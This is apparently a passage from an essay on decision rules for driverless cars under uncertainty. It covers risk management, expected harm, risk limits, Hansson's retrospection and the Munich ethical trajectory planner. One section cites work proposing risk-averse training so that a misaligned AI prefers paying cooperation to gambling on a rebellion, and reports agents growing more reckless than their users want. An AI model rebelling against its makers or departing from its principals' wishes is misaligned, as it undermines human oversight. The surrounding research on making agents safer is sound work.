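Noah Goodall, a transport engineer, agrees that trolley problems are too narrow a guide, but he wants to replace them with calculation. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016), he imagines a car deciding whether to change lanes. It estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Less dramatic choices, such as how much room to leave beside a pedestrian, also carry some risk. Once these choices are written into software, any imbalance in how they distribute risk among road users will cause crashes.

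His example of risk management comes from a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving to the left lane would give it a better view of the light but create some dangers, which the patent lists with sample numbers.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
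| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses its present view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The penalties add up to 8 if the car's route goes straight on and 58 if it turns right. The car should move only if the value of the better view exceeds the total for its route.

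Goodall values this method partly because it is transparent. After a crash, investigators could read the calculation and trace the decision, and engineers could adjust the numbers. For example, in the patent's illustrative figures, interfering with a right turn has the same penalty as a one-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian, and anyone who sees the table can object to that.

He also quotes official American values from 2015: $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for saving one person an hour of travel. At those rates, preventing one death is worth as much as saving about 80 years of travel time. If a harm of 100 in the running example represents a death, and slowing gently delays one passenger by three seconds, the delay costs about one cent. The car should then slow whenever the chance of a child is above roughly one in 500 million. A car designed with these values would be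 very cautious but could still drive.

Goodall doesn't think the plain formula is enough. Officials use the value of a statistical life to choose among safety improvements, but it doesn't entitle anyone to kill a person by paying $9.4 million. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. This would change the earlier comparison between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing a hundred people to 0.01 each. If a life counted double when death was almost certain, the one person's risk would count as 1.8, against 1.0 for the hundred, so she would be spared. The change also departs from expected utility theory, because the value of an outcome would depend on its probability. Goodall is the leading advocate of calculation in this debate, but this suggestion brings him quite close to Lundgren's position.

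### One estimate, four rules

In the running example, the choice depends heavily on the rule. The table shows the results of applying four rules to the same probabilities, 99% and 1%. A harm of 40 or more counts as a serious injury. The results assume that hitting the child could be fatal even at the lower speed and that a rear-end collision is never fatal.

| Rule | Keep speed | Slow gently | Brake hard |
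|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected harm | 1.0 | **0.4** | 1.5 |
| Make the worst possible harm as small as possible | 100 | 40 | **5** |
| Allow at most a 5% chance of serious injury | Permitted (1%) | Permitted (1%) | Permitted (0%) |
| Allow no chance of killing anyone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

A car that minimises expected harm slows gently. A car that avoids the worst case, or that rejects any chance of killing, brakes hard. The 5% limit permits all three actions, so a car with no other rule could keep its speed. The definition of a serious injury also matters. If it included a sore neck, the 5% limit would forbid only hard braking, which has a 30% chance of causing one.

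The rules also require different information from the estimate. Avoiding the worst case requires a list of what could happen but no probabilities, so a reachable set would be enough. The ban depends only on whether a probability is zero. This is a problem with softmax, which never gives any category exactly zero, so a car that combined the two would brake hard for every object in its lane. Other software makes the opposite mistake, as *CoSel* found when some paths with a predicted risk of zero hit another road user. The 5% limit requires only that the estimate be on the correct side of 5%. Of the four rules, only expected harm responds to every change in the probability, although the car still changes its action only at certain thresholds.

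### Expected harm and rare disasters

The usual complaint about minimising expected harm is that it treats a 1% chance of a disaster as no worse than a certain harm one hundredth the size. Many people would accept a larger certain harm to avoid the risk of disaster. Hansson also objects that it puts everything on one numerical scale. A holiday in Hawaii is clearly better than an apple, but nobody can say how many apples it is worth, and raising an offer from 1,000 apples to 1,001 hardly makes it more tempting.

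Defenders of expected utility theory can reply that it is more flexible than it looks. They usually argue from axioms, such as the sure-thing principle. Suppose that the car should slow if the driver behind is alert, and also if he is distracted. If the car's action doesn't affect whether he is alert, the principle implies that it should slow without knowing. Mathematicians have proved that if someone's choices satisfy this principle and several similar conditions, utilities can be assigned so that those choices maximise expected utility.

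But the proof doesn't say what the utilities are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an outcome that is twice as good needn't have twice the utility. A designer who is especially worried about disasters could square the harms before averaging them:

- keep speed: 0.01 × 100² = 100
- slow gently: 0.01 × 40² = 16
- brake hard: 0.3 × 5² = 7.5

Now the car brakes hard. Raising the harms to any power above about 1.64 has the same effect. This answers the complaint about disasters, but it exposes a gap in the two-step view. A car can't maximise expected utility until someone has decided how quickly utility falls as harm grows, and the axioms leave that decision open. The reply also doesn't answer people who think that some harms don't belong on a common scale.

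### Planning for the worst

A planner that always guards against the worst case will react the same way to a 1% chance that a child is present as to a one-in-a-billion chance. This would be unworkable in real traffic. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, describes a driver who approaches a queue of stopped cars at high speed and moves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. A car that had to guarantee its safety would take evasive action many times a day, which Goodall calls impractical and dangerous. At 100 km/h a car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry about eight, and nobody can predict for certain what nearby vehicles will do in that time.

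The rule also depends heavily on which outcomes are listed. If hard braking could kill the driver behind, its worst case would be about as bad as that of keeping speed, and the rule would no longer favour either.

Preparing for the worst is more attractive when the probabilities are poorly known. Suppose an engineer knows only that the chance of a child is between 0.1% and 10%. The expected harm is then between 0.1 and 10 for keeping speed and between 0.04 and 4 for slowing gently, while hard braking stays at 1.5. Minimising expected harm gives no answer, because the ranges overlap. A planner that assumed the worst probability in the range would brake hard. This approach uses what the engineer knows and still ignores one-in-a-billion dangers, unless they fall within the range. But someone has to justify the 10%, and in unfamiliar conditions that may be as hard as finding a single good estimate.

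### Limits on risk

Limits appeal especially to absolutists, who hold that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they do. Absolutists also need a rule for acts that might turn out to be of that kind. They can't plausibly forbid every act that might kill someone, because that would rule out driving a friend to the airport. A natural solution is to forbid an act only if the chance is above some limit.

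One objection is that any limit is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how going to a football match could be entirely acceptable when there is a 27% chance that it breaks a promise, but strictly prohibited when the chance is 28%.

Frank Jackson, who devised the case of Jill, and Michael Smith raised a more technical problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. She accepts that she may kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but must never kill someone who threatens them unknowingly. She can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

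Suppose that she allows herself at most a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and that each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. She may shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. If she applied the limit to each shot separately, she would be allowed to kill both with two bullets but not with one, and the number of bullets surely shouldn't matter.

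Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. A car that doesn't slow down for an object with a 1% chance of being a child is well within a 5% limit. After six such objects, the chance that it has hit a child is 5.9%. Over the 10,000 encounters considered earlier, it would hit about 100 children without breaking the limit. Engineers would have to decide whether the limit applies to an encounter, a journey, a car's lifetime or a whole fleet.

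According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answer that the limit should apply to each potential victim. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 4% chance of wrongful death. But critics, including the philosopher Michael Huemer, point out that the problem returns when several acts put the same person at risk. Under this version, it would also be better to expose a great many people to a risk just under the limit than one person to a risk just over it, even if someone in the larger group would almost certainly die.

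Tarsney's reply is more ambitious. He tries to derive a limit from a principle that almost everyone accepts, called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. His example is a man with tickets to a match who may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If there was no promise, he would rather watch the match than paint. At a 50% chance of a promise, the probabilities are:

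| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Painting | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 50% |
| Watching the match without having promised | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is not behind the match in any row, so he ought to paint. If the chance of a promise were 49%, the match would be ahead by 51% to 49% in the third row, and the argument would fail. The 50% limit is therefore not arbitrary in the simplest cases.

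This limit is very lax, however. Tarsney accepts that a judge shouldn't feel free to punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He presents his result as a minimum that other principles could add to, and says that the limit falls when people are also unsure about their other reasons. In the skiers case, he argues that the marksman makes two choices even if she uses one bullet. He admits that this has a strange result. If she can only shoot both or neither, she makes just one choice, and shooting both becomes wrong.

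Arbitrariness seems a tolerable fault in a rule for machines, since engineers have to choose exact figures for braking distances too. The way risks add up is a more serious fault. A sensible response is to use a limit only to screen out the worst options, and then minimise expected harm among those that remain. In the running example, a car that follows this rule with a limit of 5% slows gently. The limit never changes its choice, because expected harm already favours hard braking above 3.75%. A limit of 0.5% would make the car brake hard at 1%, which would protect every child but cause nearly four times the total harm of slowing gently. Anyone who wants the stricter limit therefore needs a reason not to simply add up rear-end injuries and weigh the total against injuries to children.

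### Bans that leave room for risk

A ban on any chance of killing forbids almost everything. In the running example it permits hard braking only because the table sets the chance of death in a rear-end collision at zero. Real rear-end collisions sometimes kill, so the ban would forbid all three actions and leave the planner with no instructions. Risk management always recommends an action, which Goodall counts as an advantage.

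Strict priorities between rules can also lead to bad decisions. Gerdes and Thornton (2015) proposed a car that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall objects that such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, when braking would make the collision much milder.

Absolutists have tried two main solutions. The simpler one is to ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022) says in *Deontological decision theory* that this would let absolutist theories give enough guidance about risky acts. But the cut-off has to be very low, because a planner that ignored every probability below 2% would ignore the child and be back to acting on its best guess.

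The other way is to represent the ban with utilities that have a ceiling. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives can never have a utility above 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then always wrong. An act that might kill one can be right, but only if the probability of killing someone is below 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% and the act saves enough lives. If the benefits of a car journey could never exceed 0.1 on that scale, the same reasoning would allow a risk of at most one in 10,000.

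This seems the best version of the ban, because it explains where the limit comes from and sets a stricter one for trivial benefits. Kolker and colleagues mention a worry that if the acceptable risk depends on the benefits, the ban may become an elaborate form of utilitarianism, which absolutists wanted to avoid.

### Looking back from every outcome

Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, the test of whether a choice still looks defensible from each possible outcome, isn't tied to one moral theory. It judges an action only by comparison with the alternatives. Hansson didn't say exactly how to make the comparison, so Kolker and colleagues had to work out the details for their program. They use four ideas:

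- A branch is one way that events could unfold after an action, with a probability.
- A utility class is a group of outcomes that people can sensibly compare with numbers. The classes have an order, and any gain or loss in a higher class outweighs everything in the classes below.
- A forbidden state is a condition that a moral rule prohibits, such as having deceived someone.
- Negative retrospection means finding, at the end of a branch, that the decision was a bad one given what the agent knew. Hansson avoids the word "regret", because people often regret things that they couldn't have foreseen.

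The program compares each branch with every branch of the other actions. A branch is indefensible only if it turned out worse than a branch it was compared with and its action also had worse prospects at the start. The program then adds up the probabilities of each action's defensible branches and picks the action with the highest total.

In the apple-and-coin case, the holiday in Hawaii belongs to the higher utility class and the apple to the lower one. There are three branches: taking the apple, tossing the coin and winning, and tossing the coin and losing. Someone who takes the apple does worse than someone who wins the holiday, and he gave up a 50% chance of something in the higher class. His branch is therefore indefensible, and the apple scores 0. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can answer, as before, that the coin offered better prospects, so both coin branches are defensible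 and the coin scores 1.

### The library test

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an invented university library run by software. A student starts revising the night before a test. The software detects that everyone else on the course has borrowed the same book, and it can either recommend the book or ignore the information. Recommending it means using the other students' data without their consent, and there is a 5% chance that they find out. There is a 60% chance that the student follows the recommendation and uses the book, which raises the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. The student's overall chance of passing is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% with the recommendation and 30% without.

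They ran the program with five sets of values. The expected utilities in the table follow from the probabilities.

| What counts | Recommend | Ignore | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing, +1; others finding out, −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing, +1; others finding out, −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Others finding out, −1, in a higher class than passing, +1 | −0.05 in the higher class | 0 in the higher class | Ignore |
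| Passing, +1; misuse of data forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

With the last set of values, every branch after a recommendation includes the forbidden misuse of data, so recommending scores 0. Ignoring the book is indefensible only if the student fails, which has a 70% probability, so it gets the higher score of 0.3.

In the first three rows the program chooses the action with the higher expected utility. It always does so when there is only one utility class and no forbidden state, because any criticism of the action with the highest expected utility can be answered by citing its better prospects. That action therefore always scores 1, and every other action has at least one branch that can't be defended. Unless its designers add classes or forbidden states, the program differs from an expected utility maximiser only in the reasons it can give.

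Those additions can have surprising effects. Working through the program's rules by hand for the running example gives these scores:

| How the designer treats hitting the child | Keep speed | Slow gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a harm on the common scale | 0.99 | **1** | 0.70 |
| As a loss in a higher utility class | 0.99 | 0.99 | **1** |
| As a forbidden state | **0.99** | **0.99** | 0.70 |

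On the common scale, the car slows gently. If harm to a child is put in a higher utility class, the car brakes hard, as it would for any nonzero chance that a child is there. Kolker and colleagues recognise this weakness of utility classes, which could also lead someone to give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday.

The result in the last row is much worse. When hitting the child is forbidden, the program gives slowing gently and keeping speed the same score, because neither can be defended if the object is a child, and the probability of that is 1% in both cases. Hard braking scores lowest because 30% of the time it causes an injury that slowing gently would probably have avoided. The score measures how likely an indefensible outcome is, but not how bad it would be. A person using Hansson's test informally would be unlikely to make this mistake, so the problem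 seems to be the scoring rule for cases where no action is fully defensible.

The library test couldn't have revealed this, because its forbidden state was certain to follow one action and impossible after the other. The test also covered only one scenario with two actions, and the researchers wrote its branches by hand. The program has no planner to generate branches, and finding them all for a real street might take too long. It also can't represent doubt about the utilities, although changing the value of others finding out from −4.7 to −4.9 would reverse its choice in the library. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the program's reasoning resonates with people, but they didn't ask people whether it does.

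### Giving a machine an attitude to risk

Researchers who work on AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, have begun to treat the choice of decision rule as a question about the agent's attitude to risk. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether an agent should adopt its user's attitude and which attitudes designers should rule out. They warn that an agent could be reckless because its user is or because it is poorly designed. In a summary of that work, they say that most people are at least moderately averse to risk, though attitudes vary widely. An agent that maximised the expected amount of money would therefore often act against its user's wishes.

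Philosophers have debated the same question about people who decide for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a government that can either cut air pollution, which would lengthen lives fairly uniformly by an average of six months, or prevent rare fatal accidents, which would lengthen them by an average of three. Lara Buchak argues that the government should evaluate the effects on each person by that person's own attitude to risk, which might favour preventing accidents. Luc Bovens thinks that someone deciding for a patient may reasonably be more cautious than the patient. Neither view settles how cautious a car should be, since the passenger and the child may have different attitudes to risk and the car doesn't know the child's.

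Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that they prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. The aim is safety, because a risk-averse system with goals its makers didn't intend would tend to accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried this on four language models. They used a utility function that flattens as wealth x grows:

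u(x) = −exp(−0.01x), with x in dollars

An agent with this function values a half-chance of $100 at about $38, so it takes the $40. It prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5, so it doesn't always choose the certain payment. But the function gives extreme results for large sums. A half-chance of any prize, however big, is worth at most 100 × ln 2, or about $69, to the agent.

In one of the test questions, the agent has $70,000 and must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it chooses fails, it loses everything. The intended answer is the $28,000 gamble, although the other's expected gain is nearly 50 times larger, because at these stakes the function's ranking depends almost entirely on the chance of losing everything. An expected utility maximiser can therefore behave much like a planner designed to avoid the worst case,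 depending on how its designers set one number and on the size of the stakes.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote a short description of a risk-averse character and trained the models to behave as if they were always given it. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best versions of two models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples. For the other two models, training on worked examples did as well or better. One trained model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which nobody had intended.

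The most relevant result for moral decisions is that, in the two models that learned the attitude to risk best, it carried over strongly from money to computing time, but more weakly to saving lives and to handling another person's money. Designers therefore can't assume that a system trained to be careful with its own resources will be equally careful with other people's safety.

An agent's attitude to risk can also change without any such training. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that have to stop when their resources run out. The prospect of having to stop can make them more cautious or more reckless than the person they act for would want, even if their original goal matched that person's.

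## Who should bear the risk

A machine's attitude to risk determines how much danger it will accept, but not who will face it. Premise 3 also requires its decision rule to distribute the danger correctly. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the danger to the cyclist, while moving left increases the danger to the car's passengers, because the lorry is much heavier than the car. Every position in the lane divides the risk between the cyclist and the passengers, even if the car's engineers never thought about fairness.

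Carmakers have a reason to favour passengers. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that driverless cars should minimise overall risk but preferred cars that put their own safety first. National crash statistics might not reveal the effect of this. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that a system can reduce the total number of crashes while shifting danger from people inside vehicles to pedestrians and cyclists.

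### What official bodies recommend

In 2020, an expert group set up by the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of driverless vehicles. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already produced a code. Both documents focus mainly on managing risk. The German code refers to balancing risks, while the EU group regards unavoidable-crash dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and recommends using "shared ethical principles".

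According to Geisslinger, the official guidance prioritizes preventing personal injury over preventing property damage and rules out treating people differently by age or gender. He also reads the German code as allowing a benefit to one person to outweigh a risk to another. The EU group wants pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users, and wants to encourage a "culture of responsibility".

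This advice clearly rules out a car that protects only its passengers, but an engineer can't use it to choose between two positions in the lane. "Similar protection" could mean that a cyclist is no more likely to be in a collision than a passenger, or that her expected harm is no greater. The second is much more demanding, because the same collision hurts a cyclist far more than a passenger.

### The Munich planner

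Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, turned such recommendations into software at the Technical University of Munich. Their 2022 preprint of the same title describes a planner that repeats four steps many times during a journey:

1. It generates many possible paths, combining different positions across the road with different speeds, and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user.
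2. It sorts the paths by validity, partly by checking them against a limit on acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best group available.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then starts again.

Each path covers the next two seconds. A neural network predicts every other road user's most likely movement and a bell-shaped spread around it. From this spread and the shapes of the vehicles, the software calculates p, the probability of a collision at each moment. It multiplies p by H, the estimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest value of p × H is that person's risk for the whole path.

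The harm estimate starts with how abruptly a collision would change each party's velocity:

change in velocity of A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian weighing 75 kg at 10 metres per second. The pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A formula fitted to American crash records then converts these changes into probabilities of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people without protection. The estimated risks from the same possible collision are therefore very different for the passengers and the pedestrian.

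Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age, gender and quality of life. They also decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

The second step divides the paths into those the car can't physically follow, those predicted to lead to a collision, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind her if that is valid. When no valid path exists, the planner ignores speed and comfort and chooses by risk alone. Like the compromise suggested earlier, the planner uses the limit only to screen paths, so it can always recommend one.

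Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to set the limit, based on how much risk people will accept in exchange for mobility. As with other limits of this kind, small permitted risks can still add up over a journey.

### Four terms in the cost

For valid paths, the planner adds the costs of risk, lost mobility and discomfort. The risk cost has four terms, where R_i is the risk to road user i and n is the number of road users:

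- total risk: J_B = sum of all R_i ÷ n
- equality: J_E = sum of the differences between every pair of risks ÷ number of pairs
- the worst-off: J_M = (greatest harm to anyone)^γ, with γ at least 1
- responsibility: J_R = sum of r_i × R_i, where r_i is at least 0 and less than 1

The planner combines them with adjustable weights:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B ÷ n) × J_R

Geisslinger gives this version in his dissertation. Equation 7 in the preprint instead subtracts the total-risk term from itself, so the two cancel and total risk no longer directly affects the planner's choice. This must be a misprint, since the accompanying text says the responsibility term belongs there.

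The worst-off term depends only on how badly someone could be hurt, regardless of how likely that is. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. Possible harms are usually much larger numbers than risks, which are harms multiplied by a small probability, so the exponent γ shrinks the term to a comparable size.

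Dividing by n means that the planner gives up less speed on a busier street to protect the same person from the same danger, which seems undesirable. A risk of 0.01 to one pedestrian adds 0.005 to the total-risk term if there are two road users, but only 0.0005 if there are twenty. The penalty for a slower journey doesn't shrink in the same way. The equality term doesn't correct this, because it shrinks too. The worst-off term and the limit on risk don't depend on n, so they would still offer some protection.

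### Discounting the risk to people at fault

The responsibility term makes the planner give less weight to a person's risk if that person is responsible for the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise three grounds for holding someone responsible. The person may have broken a traffic rule, which the software checks by working out where each road user could legally and physically go. They may be driving a heavy vehicle, which endangers others however well they drive. Or they may have had more opportunity to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front.

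One aim of the discount is to stop people from exploiting cautious cars, for example by stepping out in front of them knowing they will brake. Geisslinger accepts that critics may see the discount as a punishment. Without safeguards it could become one, because a large enough discount would reward the car for increasing the risk to someone who had broken a rule. He prevents this by tying the discount to the weight on total risk and keeping r_i below 1, so that the risk to that person always counts.

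The term is a problem in the running example because the planner has no information about age. A child who has run into the road has probably gone where traffic rules don't allow, so unless somebody adds an exception, the planner will discount the child's risk as it would for an adult who had stepped out as a prank. Geisslinger and colleagues concede the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's similar point that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one running for his life. They leave the size of the discounts to future research.

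### Two paths and three people

The total-risk and equality terms can conflict. Suppose three people are on the road and the car can take either of two paths.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the first person | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Risk to the second person | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Risk to the third person | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Total-risk term (the mean) | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Equality term (the mean difference) | 0.020 | 0 |
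| Both terms, equally weighted | 0.040 | 0.025 |

If the planner minimises total risk, it takes path A. If it gives equality the same weight, it takes path B, although this makes two of the three people worse off. The worst-off term could favour either path, because it depends on how each risk divides into probability and harm. The third person's risk of 0.04 might be a 5% chance of a harm of 0.8 or a 40% chance of a harm of 0.1.

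It isn't obvious which path is fairer. The third person can complain that path A exposes her to four times as much risk as anyone else. But choosing B over A lowers her risk by 0.015 and raises each of the others' risks by 0.015. If the strength of a complaint depends on how much better off someone would be on the other path, the three complaints are equally strong, and the two against B outnumber the one against A. If it depends on how much risk someone faces, the third person has the strongest complaint. Contractualists who agree that people may object to their prospects before the outcome is known could still disagree about this case.

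The equality term also faces the levelling-down objection. A path C that gave all three people a risk of 0.04 would leave nobody better off than on path A, and the first two people would face four times as much risk. But the two terms add up to 0.040 + 0 = 0.040 for path C, the same as for path A. With equal weights, they don't favour A, and a slightly higher weight on equality would make the planner choose C. That can't be right, so if equality has any value here, it must be worth less than equal weighting implies.

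The formulas also leave out who benefits from the journey. The equality term is the same whether the first two people are the car's passengers and the third is a cyclist, or the first two are cyclists and the third is a passenger. This matters if, as Hansson thinks, exposing people to a risk is easier to justify when they share in its benefits. The planner partly addresses this by assigning slightly more responsibility to motorised road users, but it does so because of the danger they cause, not because of what they gain.

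The responsibility term doesn't change the choice in this example. Even if the third person is almost wholly to blame, with r close to 1, the penalty is about 0.027 for path A and 0.017 for path B. The discount applies only to total risk, so the risk to her still counts in full towards inequality.

### Choosing the weights

Geisslinger uses three hypothetical choices, each involving two people, to argue that no single principle is enough. In each choice, following one principle leads to an option that most people would probably reject.

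| Principle applied alone | Option it selects | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0; the other is safe | Each has a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1; the other is safe |
| The worst-off | Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Each has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

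The second row is a decisive case against using equality alone. The first is more open to dispute, since a utilitarian could defend the selected option for its lower expected harm (0.5 against 0.6). In the third, the expected harms are close (1.1 against 1.0), and a cautious person might well agree with the worst-off principle.

Geisslinger ran an online survey to find weights for a combination. Participants answered nine questions like those in the table as observers who weren't involved, an idea he took from Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. After he removed people who had answered too quickly, 247 remained. On average, their answers gave weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality.

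With these weights, the planner narrowly chooses path A. Leaving out the worst-off term, path A scores 0.53 × 0.020 + 0.12 × 0.020 = 0.0130 and path B scores 0.53 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0133, where lower is better. The planner would choose path B if equality had more than a quarter of the weight of total risk, but in the survey it had slightly less than a quarter.

The survey gives some support to the model, since some set of weights fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. It gives much weaker support to the average weights. About 80% of the participants were men, and most came from Germany. They also disagreed a great deal, especially about the worst-off, so the averages may describe hardly anyone's view. As Hölzer notes, survey data can show how people judge but not whether their judgements are justified, and a representative survey would have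 the same limit.

Setting all the weights equal isn't neutral either. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) scored four ways of dealing with a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. When they gave equal weight to the interests of a policymaker, a driver and the cyclist, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind scored worst. This was partly because in their model close following was unpleasant for the cyclist as well as the driver, while passing with a wide gap took the car further across the centre line. Few cyclists would accept a close pass as fair just because their interests had counted for a third. Different weights changed the ranking considerably.

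### What 2,000 simulations compared

Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. The standard planner had no risk term in its cost function. The selfish planner minimised the risk to its own car. The ethical planner shared risk among all road users by the principles described above. These principles had equal weights in the article and the survey's weights in the dissertation. The results allow two comparisons, only one of which tests whether representing uncertainty helps.

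Unlike the standard planner, the selfish one takes uncertainty into account, but it ignores risks to anyone outside the car. The standard planner otherwise worked the same way and presumably avoided predicted collisions, so it was close to a car that acts on its best guess. It had the highest risks and the most harm for every group, including pedestrians and cyclists. Even a selfish response to uncertainty therefore seems to protect other people, probably because most collisions that a car avoids would also have hurt someone else. This is some of the most direct evidence that representing uncertainty can reduce harm, but it would be more convincing if Geisslinger and colleagues had also tested a planner that kept a larger safety margin without estimating probabilities.

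The selfish and ethical planners use the same estimates and differ only in values. In the dissertation, total harm was 15.54 with the selfish planner and 15.21 with the ethical one, about 2% less. The ethical planner increased harm to the car's occupants by 0.51 and reduced harm to everyone else by 0.84. The average estimated risk to the car was about 50% higher than with the selfish planner, but still tiny.

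Geisslinger also tested each principle alone. Minimising total risk led to the least total harm, 14.90, of which 1.58 fell on pedestrians and cyclists. Equality alone cut their harm to 0.89, mostly by shifting it to people in motor vehicles. The ethical planner's figure for pedestrians and cyclists was 1.50, much nearer to the total-risk result, as one would expect from its low weight on equality. Used alone, the worst-off principle produced the highest peak risks of the three for every group, including the pedestrians and cyclists it might seem designed to protect.

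These differences are small compared with the effect of a single crash. One badly injured person can add almost 1 to the total, so one crash more or less could reverse the ethical planner's 0.33 advantage over the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data on accidents. The estimated risks are better evidence that sharing risk changes who gets hurt, because they come from many more situations, but the planners used those same estimates to choose their paths.

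### The limits of the test

The other road users in the simulations followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so a vehicle behind might slowly run into it, which a human driver would normally avoid. Geisslinger and colleagues left out the responsibility principle because they couldn't test it sensibly under these conditions. Some scenes were also deliberately dangerous. In a 2023 competition that used scenes from the same collection, the winning programs in two rounds solved only 36% and 50% of the scenes. The harm totals therefore can't be used to predict harm on ordinary roads.

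A more basic limit is that the planner represents uncertainty only about where other road users will go. It assumes that the car has detected, located and classified them correctly. In the running example, the uncertainty is about what the object is. If the perception software passes on only its best guess, "bag", the planner doesn't treat the object as a road user and assigns it no risk, so none of the four principles can protect the child.

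Fairness depends partly on the accuracy of the risk estimates. Hölzer notes that sensors have more difficulty detecting small people, such as children, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Even a planner with fair weights will expose children to more risk if the car detects them later than adults. Fixing this requires better sensing or lower speeds where children are likely to be present, and changing the equality term is no substitute.

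The researchers had validated the planner only in simulation when their university announced plans to test it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

### Kirchmair and Paulo's criticism

The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo soon responded in the same journal with the two-page *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). It cites both sides of an old dispute in bioethics. Beauchamp and Childress guide medical decisions by a short list of principles. Gert, Culver and Clouser objected that such a list doesn't tell a doctor what to do when the principles conflict.

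Later papers describe similar objections to the Munich planner and others like it. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report the complaint that some of the Munich planner's principles are taken out of context and may directly conflict in some scenarios. Suryana and colleagues mention criticism that it is unclear how the designers of such planners select the principles and resolve conflicts, or how the resulting decisions fit what the law and society expect.

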